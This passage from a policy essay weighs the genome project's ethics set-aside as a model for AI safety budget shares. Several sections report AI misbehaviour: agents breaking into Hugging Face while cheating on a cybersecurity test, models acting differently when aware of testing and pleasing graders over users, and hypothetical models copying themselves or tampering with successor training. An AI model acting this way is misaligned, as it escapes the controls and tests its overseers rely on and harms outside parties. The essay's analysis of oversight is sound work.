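The genome project's 3 or 5 percent share for ethics did not come from a calculation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to calculate how much compute should go to AI safety and who should give it up. His model follows one company for 18 months as its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the chance of losing control of AI. A regulator tries to minimize that chance while limiting how much service customers may lose and how long any advance may be delayed.

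In the model, half of the usual safety learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so raising that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Safety can receive a constant share of up to 14.77 percent if the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of their services over the 18 months and capability research loses nothing.

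In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work is 75 percent. A company that takes the compute from customers and spends more of it early can reduce the chance to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project and assumes several other inputs, including the two halves of the learning rule.

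The model is more useful for showing what a percentage leaves open, such as who gives up the compute. If customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs once the 18 months are over, delaying that research causes a large loss, and customers should give up the compute. If few of those chips can serve customers, slowing capability research causes the smaller loss. Gan puts the dividing line at a customer share of 63.5 percent after completion.

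In most of Gan's cases, safety should receive its largest share relative to customers at the start, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. The genome project instead raised its ethics share over time, from 3 percent to 5 percent.

Gan also gives qualified support to a fixed share. In his tests, committing to one before anyone knows which safety methods will work does little harm, unless safety research also speeds up capabilities. That exception matters because auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research.

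### Two kinds of research

In these proposals, "safety" mostly means technical work on the AI systems themselves. Researchers look for ways to detect when a model gives false but convincing answers, understand its inner workings, or test whether it can do something dangerous. Most of this requires access to advanced models, and often a lot of compute.

The ELSI program mostly paid for research on a technology's effects on people and institutions. For AI, the equivalent would be a study of how employers use it to choose among applicants, or of who is liable when it gives bad medical advice. This research mostly needs money for salaries and access to the people affected, so a quarter of a research budget could support far more of it than a quarter of a company's compute would.

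The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues want would cover both technical and social research, but their list of needs is mostly technical. It includes honesty, robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as reducing bias, assessing risk in its social context and defending society against misuse. They don't say how to divide the share between the two, so a company could meet the target with technical work alone and have nobody studying AI's effects on workers. The compute pledges and proposals do not, in practice, cover social research.

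### Who cites the genome project

People have cited the HGP for several purposes in debates about AI. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) uses it to argue for more public spending. It cites the $2.7 billion HGP and the $144 billion Apollo program as evidence that large investments in science produce wide benefits.

Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review around mid-2024, calls the HGP a "playbook" for AI. She wants governments, universities and companies to cooperate across borders and build an open language model for public use. She cites the HGP's American leadership of an international effort, its agreement to release DNA sequences within 24 hours, and its public funding, which helped private industry grow.

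She includes the ethics program among the safeguards but describes its share inconsistently, first as a required 5 percent of the HGP's annual budget and later as "up to 5 percent". The law set a minimum share, and it applied to a smaller base than the annual budget. Coral also thinks that the government's AI Safety Institute was too limited because it dealt only with safety and risk. She likes the HGP as a public project with ethics research attached, so her essay gives little support to a safety share inside private companies.

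Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student in science policy, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson cite the ethics program as a warning in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They write that ELSI research was widely thought to have affected neither policy nor the technical work. They give no source for this judgment, which echoes the program's early critics. It is too harsh, given the employment commission's change of position and the HGP's new DNA donors.

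They still wanted research agencies to dedicate funding to AI's ethical, policy and safety problems, though not a fixed percentage, and to put as much of this work as possible inside technical projects. Grants would also include earmarked money for training students in ethics. Integration suits technical safety work well, because the people who build a system are often the ones who can change it. It is riskier for research on social effects, as the hemochromatosis study showed, because the project's designers may choose the questions.

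Stanford University tried a form of integration that needs no large budget. Bernstein, Rajala and Levi (2021), in *ESR*, describe a panel that reviews proposals for one of the university's main AI grant programs. Researchers receive no money until they have worked with the panel on how their project could harm society. In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of the researchers who had dealt with the panel felt it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. The panel's founders reported these results, which rely on researchers' judgments of their own work. Still, a panel that can withhold money has more power over a project than the ELSI program had, although it funds no independent research.

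Others complain that the AI debate has largely ignored earlier technologies. In *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) reviewed 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018. Almost all of the documents called for an ethical and legal framework and related activities, such as research on ethical, legal and social implications, but lessons from governing other new technologies had hardly featured in the discussion. The paper also cites critics who say that companies promote ethics partly to delay binding rules. Critics of the HGP similarly called its ethics money a smokescreen.

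None of these writers uses the genome project's 5 percent to argue that AI companies should reserve a share for technical safety. The numbers in the 2026 proposals come from other sources.

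## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Dolan and colleagues use the phrase "the ELSI hypothesis" for the idea that the best way to get well-informed policy for the HGP was to reserve money for it inside the project's own budget. Proposals for an AI safety share rest on a similar idea, which depends on four premises:

- A fixed share protects the work from people who would rather spend the money on something else.
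- The protected work finds risks that developers would otherwise miss.
- The findings change what developers, or the institutions around them, do.
- Someone can hold an AI developer to its share, as Congress held the NIH.

The genome program's history is good evidence on protection, discovery and influence, but poor evidence on whether anyone can make a company spend a fixed share of its budget on studying risks, because the set-aside never applied to companies.

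### Whether a share protects the work

The NIH's share has lasted, while the DOE's and the Dutch one ended. Only the NIH's was backed by both a law and a permanent institute. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute had neither, and the team meant to use the compute lasted less than a year.

A supporter of fixed shares can answer that even a broken pledge is useful if it contains a number. When Fortune reported that the team had never received its 20 percent, readers could compare the report with a published figure. They could not have checked a promise to "invest heavily" in safety this way. But the number only helped outsiders notice the failure after insiders had talked to a reporter.

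The genome program's share also protected the amount of money better than the choice of subjects. Officials canceled the conference on genetics and crime and vetoed the anthology on behavioral genetics without reducing the share. In a company, the managers who set the safety budget usually choose the projects too, so they could keep the percentage the same while dropping the research they least wanted.

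### Whether the work finds the risks

ELSI researchers and staff caught some problems early, such as the HGP's reliance on a single DNA donor, but they were slow to address patents and never produced good figures on genetic discrimination. Some of their most useful results, like those on carrier tests, were reassuring. The program also built a field. Dolan and colleagues write that there was virtually no literature beforehand on how to think about a new technology's social impact.

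AI safety researchers have an advantage over the early ELSI scholars because they can experiment on the technology they study. A lawyer in 1990 could only guess how insurers would use genetic tests that did not exist yet. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehavior, has worked with OpenAI on its models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that this work showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, and that as one kind of training progresses, they can increasingly favor whatever pleases the grader over what the user asked for. Both findings matter because developers rely on tests and graders to judge whether a model is safe.

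OpenAI already had safety researchers in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A larger safety budget might have prevented this, or the company might have spent the money on other risks. The genome program is evidence only that setting aside a fixed share of the budget makes a technology's risks more likely to be discovered.

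### Whether findings change what is done

The genome program's findings took effect fastest when the people who learned of a problem worked close to those who could fix it. The agencies dealt with the single-donor problem within about a year, but the law against genetic discrimination, which needed Congress, took 18 years.

This favors an AI safety share, since most technical findings resemble the donor problem. If a developer learns that its model can evade monitoring, it can change the monitoring without a vote in Congress. The old complaint that the ELSI program had no route into policy would matter less for technical safety research. It would still apply to research on AI's effects on hiring, medical care or liability, because legislatures, courts and regulators would have to act on the findings.

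A developer can also ignore a finding. The HGP's scientists accepted some delay to recruit new donors, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The warning applies equally to research funded by a fixed budget share.

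### A law and a company's promise

The 1993 law requires NHGRI's director to set aside the 5 percent, and outsiders can roughly check the share from published budgets. Still, the institute chose the narrower reading of an ambiguous law, which gave the ELSI program about $9.5 million less in 2023 than the broader one would have. A company under competitive pressure would have a stronger reason to choose the cheaper reading, and fewer outsiders could tell.

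Another promise from 2026 shows the problem. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI announced the actual terms in November, and many AI safety researchers considered them much narrower than the pledge, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the announcement cited a later and weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and left out Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept the Accord but not the pledge. "Employee-like" is easier to reinterpret than a percentage, but a company can also weaken a percentage commitment by redefining what the percentage is measured against.

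A government could probably hold an AI developer to a safety share if it was willing to write the rule and audit the accounts, but the genome program gives no reason to expect that a company will hold itself to one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, says that state attorneys general secured commitments from the company on its safety and security decisions, and that the nonprofit that controls it must answer for the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A settlement could include a safety share that a court could enforce against that company, and a statute could impose one on the whole industry.

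### Outside scholars and in-house staff

The ELSI program's money went mostly to people at universities, whom NHGRI did not employ. A grantee who annoyed the institute could at worst lose her next grant, whereas an AI company's safety researchers can lose their jobs. Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, and that the three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on outside evaluators. Their colleagues will have noticed the dismissals, whatever the reason for them.

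Outsiders can't study an unreleased model unless the company lets them. ELSI staff knew about the single-donor problem partly because they worked inside the project. Much technical safety research likewise needs a company's models, data and compute, so a rule that sent the whole set-aside to universities would pay for a lot of work on older or weaker systems.

Some outside groups do not seem short of money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The NIH spent just over $58 million on ELSI research in the 1990s, though a dollar bought more then. Bioethicists who wanted to study genetics in 1990 needed a funder, but a group like METR needs access to AI models at least as much as money.

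### Harm from the system itself

A DNA sequence in a database does little harm until an insurer, employer or doctor uses it. ELSI researchers therefore usually had some time to work between a discovery and any harm it might lead to. An AI system can do harm while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents, which were not yet a product, took more than 17,000 actions during the Hugging Face attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

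Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise when a company uses its own models internally, often long before it releases them. For example, a model might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the July attack supports the claim. Safety research on these risks has to happen before and during training.

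Scientists' halt to their own recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s is a closer precedent for this kind of harm, because they feared what the experiments themselves might release. Watson's generation could therefore either halt research or study its consequences, and the set-aside is an example of the second approach. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds none a perfect match. He thinks the rules for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but very dangerous, while AI that requires large resources and physical equipment might need something closer to nuclear controls.

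The genome comparison still works well for harms that come from how people use AI, and the proposals to set aside a share of compute leave those harms out. Rejecting job applicants because of an AI system's score raises much the same questions as rejecting them because of a genetic test.

### Safety work that improves the product

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is an example of safety work that is hard to classify. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs, debug unwanted behavior and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Debugging can make a model both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI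 could count its spending on such work toward a safety share under a lenient rule, but not under the strict rule that Larsen and Dean proposed for compute.

The ELSI program had only a mild version of this problem, in that some of its studies may have served partly to recruit the public for genome research. Vermeer finds that governments have had far more trouble governing nonphysical assets than physical ones. Compute is a good candidate for a share in that respect, since an inspector can count chips. But the share depends on the purpose of the work running on the chips, which is not physical.

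Some safety work probably makes models sell better, so companies would pay for it without being forced to. That weakens the case for counting such work toward the minimum, because a required share is only useful if it pays for research that the company would not have done anyway.

### Years of research and months between models

Carrier screening for cystic fibrosis became routine in the United States ten years after the NIH asked for studies of it. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a study on that schedule would report on a system its developer had replaced many times.

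The difference matters most for findings about one model. A new method for detecting deception might work on later models, just as the ELSI program's guidance on consent remained useful after the first studies ended. Research on how AI affects young workers could take several years and still be useful. So a fixed budget share suits research on methods and long-term effects better than checks on the latest model.

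An AI fund could also work faster than the NIH did. It could reserve some of its money for short projects, like the commissioned papers Juengst suggested, and keep a standing group of reviewers instead of waiting for the next round of applications.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research. It spends $7.5 billion on computing power, $2 billion on research staff, $20 million on grants to outside researchers, and the remaining $480 million on data, equipment and other costs. These numbers are invented and exclude the cost of serving customers.

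| Base | Size of base | 5 percent | One-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside grants | $20 million | $1 million | $6.7 million |
| Research staff | $2 billion | $100 million | $667 million |
| All research spending, including computing power | $10 billion | $500 million | $3.3 billion |

A rule that copied the ELSI program's base exactly would reserve $1 million, or 0.01 percent of the developer's research spending. That would pay for about three grants at the average size of the NIH's ELSI grants in the 1990s, about $300,000. Reserving one-third of the outside grants would still set aside less than 0.1 percent of research spending. If $10 million of the developer's existing grants already went to safety, it would meet either target without spending more.

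The base for the ELSI share worked because NHGRI mainly makes grants. Grants, training awards and contracts made up nearly three-quarters of its 2023 budget, but grants make up only 0.2 percent of the imaginary developer's research spending. It would be fairer to apply the ELSI program's share of NHGRI's whole budget, 3.6 percent in 2023, to all the developer's research spending, which gives $360 million.

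Five percent of staff costs would pay for 100 safety researchers at $1 million each, which might be a large increase. Tom's Guide repeats a count of more than 20,000 people working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 working specifically on safety, or about 1 percent. That count is weak evidence because it depends on how safety work is defined, but 5 percent of 20,000 would be 1,000 people. But a share of staff costs wouldn't give the researchers any compute. The staff of OpenAI's dissolved team were already on the payroll when Leike said they were "struggling for compute".

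All research spending is the best of the three bases, but a 5 percent floor on it might be too low to matter. If the developer used 6 percent of its research compute for safety, as Anthropic reported for one week in July, that would cost $450 million, and another $50 million for safety staff would meet the $500 million minimum. A one-third floor would require nearly seven times that minimum and would force the company to cut other research or raise much more money.

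Relabeling is also easy at 5 percent. A developer that did no safety research could meet the floor by reclassifying one dollar in twenty of its research spending. Meeting the higher target would require reclassifying one dollar in three, which an auditor should find much easier to detect.

Promising a fixed sum would avoid the argument over the base, but the sum would become a smaller share of a growing budget. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year, which would be 2 percent of the imaginary developer's research spending in the first year. If its research budget doubled annually, the same sum would be about 0.1 percent by the fifth. The genome program avoided this problem by setting its ethics funding as a percentage, so the funding grew with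 the budget.

### What a share clause would need

A clause that kept the genome program's strengths would first need to define more clearly than the 1993 law did the total to which its percentage applies. All research spending, recalculated every year, would be a better base than a company's outside grants or the compute it had on a certain date. The clause would also have to set one price for computing power. Otherwise, a company could inflate its safety share without doing more safety work, by valuing its chips at the rental price when it counted safety work and at their lower cost when it calculated the total.

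The developer would need to publish accounts showing the base, the safety total and the rule for classifying the work. It could give the confidential details to an auditor. Because NHGRI publishes its budgets, outsiders can see that its 2023 share looks slightly low and work out a likely reason. The genome program needed no rule on relabeling, but an AI clause would need a strict one, perhaps excluding any project requested by the company's product teams.

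Part of the money should go to outsiders whom the company does not choose. Peer review protected ELSI grantees who criticized the HGP, but it worked less well when officials could overrule the reviewers. If the imaginary developer gave a fifth of its $500 million to an outside fund, the fund would have $100 million a year, more than four times the ELSI program's 2023 budget. Reviewers without financial ties to the company would award the grants, and the company could not veto subjects. Brundage and Bryson suggest more neutral funding, directly accountable to voters, for research on how commercial AI affects society, so a public agency could run that part of the fund.

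Researchers would also need a right to publish, which ELSI grantees had and the ELSI Working Group did not. AI companies have real secrets to protect, so the right can't be as simple as it was in genetics. The terms Apollo negotiated with OpenAI are a reasonable starting point. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask it to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

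Finally, the clause should name who must receive the findings and answer them by a fixed date, to fill the gap that the House committee complained of in 1992. Findings about a company's own systems would naturally go to a board committee with the power to order changes. Findings on social effects, such as AI tools discriminating against older applicants, should go to a regulator or a legislative committee, because a board has little reason or ability to act on them.

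These conditions are demanding, and most of them would need a law. A company that adopted them voluntarily could also drop them.

### What a share cannot do

Even a well-designed budget share would not let anyone stop a project. The ELSI program could not halt the HGP or even fund a study of whether it should go ahead. Stanford's ethics review panel for AI research had more power because it could hold up grants. In its first year it reviewed 41 proposals, and it sent all the large ones and 29 percent of the small ones back to the researchers for at least one round of changes or discussion. But the panel could only recommend against funding, and the grant program made the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to other scarce resources, such as new staff positions. Companies could also attach one to compute for large training runs.

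In September 2026 six AI companies made a different kind of commitment when they signed the White House Accord with President Trump. The Accord has four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors, and is responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems they find (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The ELSI program never reported to a body with that responsibility. But the Accord is voluntary, and it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

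Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company and examine its models and procedures. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had started giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo will send six people for four months. Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

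| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Access | Power over a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI grants | Mostly the researcher, within the program's scope | No special access for most grantees | None |
| Stanford's ethics panel | The panel | Proposals before funding | Can delay funding and recommend against it |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | The assessor, within an agreed scope | Selected unreleased models, data and staff | None announced |
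| Auditors under the White House Accord | The Accord asks whether safety controls work | For each company to arrange | None; they report to the board committee |

Critics of OpenAI's program focus on its agreed scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. It also notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the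 arrangements.

The criticism is mostly fair if one judges the terms by Altman's pledge. Compared with the genome program's researchers, the assessors have given up some freedom for much better access. METR has the strongest position because it will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce will start from tests that OpenAI designed, so its position is closer to that of the researchers in the hemochromatosis study, who had to follow the questions in the study's plan.

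AI evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An outside fund drawn from a safety share could pay evaluators without making them depend on the company for their next contract.

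Evaluators in turn need research that a share could pay for. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones reported that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted they lacked "good approaches for understanding/overseeing the activity and aims of AI" when many agents work together. Better access would have given the investigators more material, but somebody still has to develop methods for understanding it. That work could take years and might help every company, including the developer's rivals, so a company is likely to neglect it unless someone requires it.
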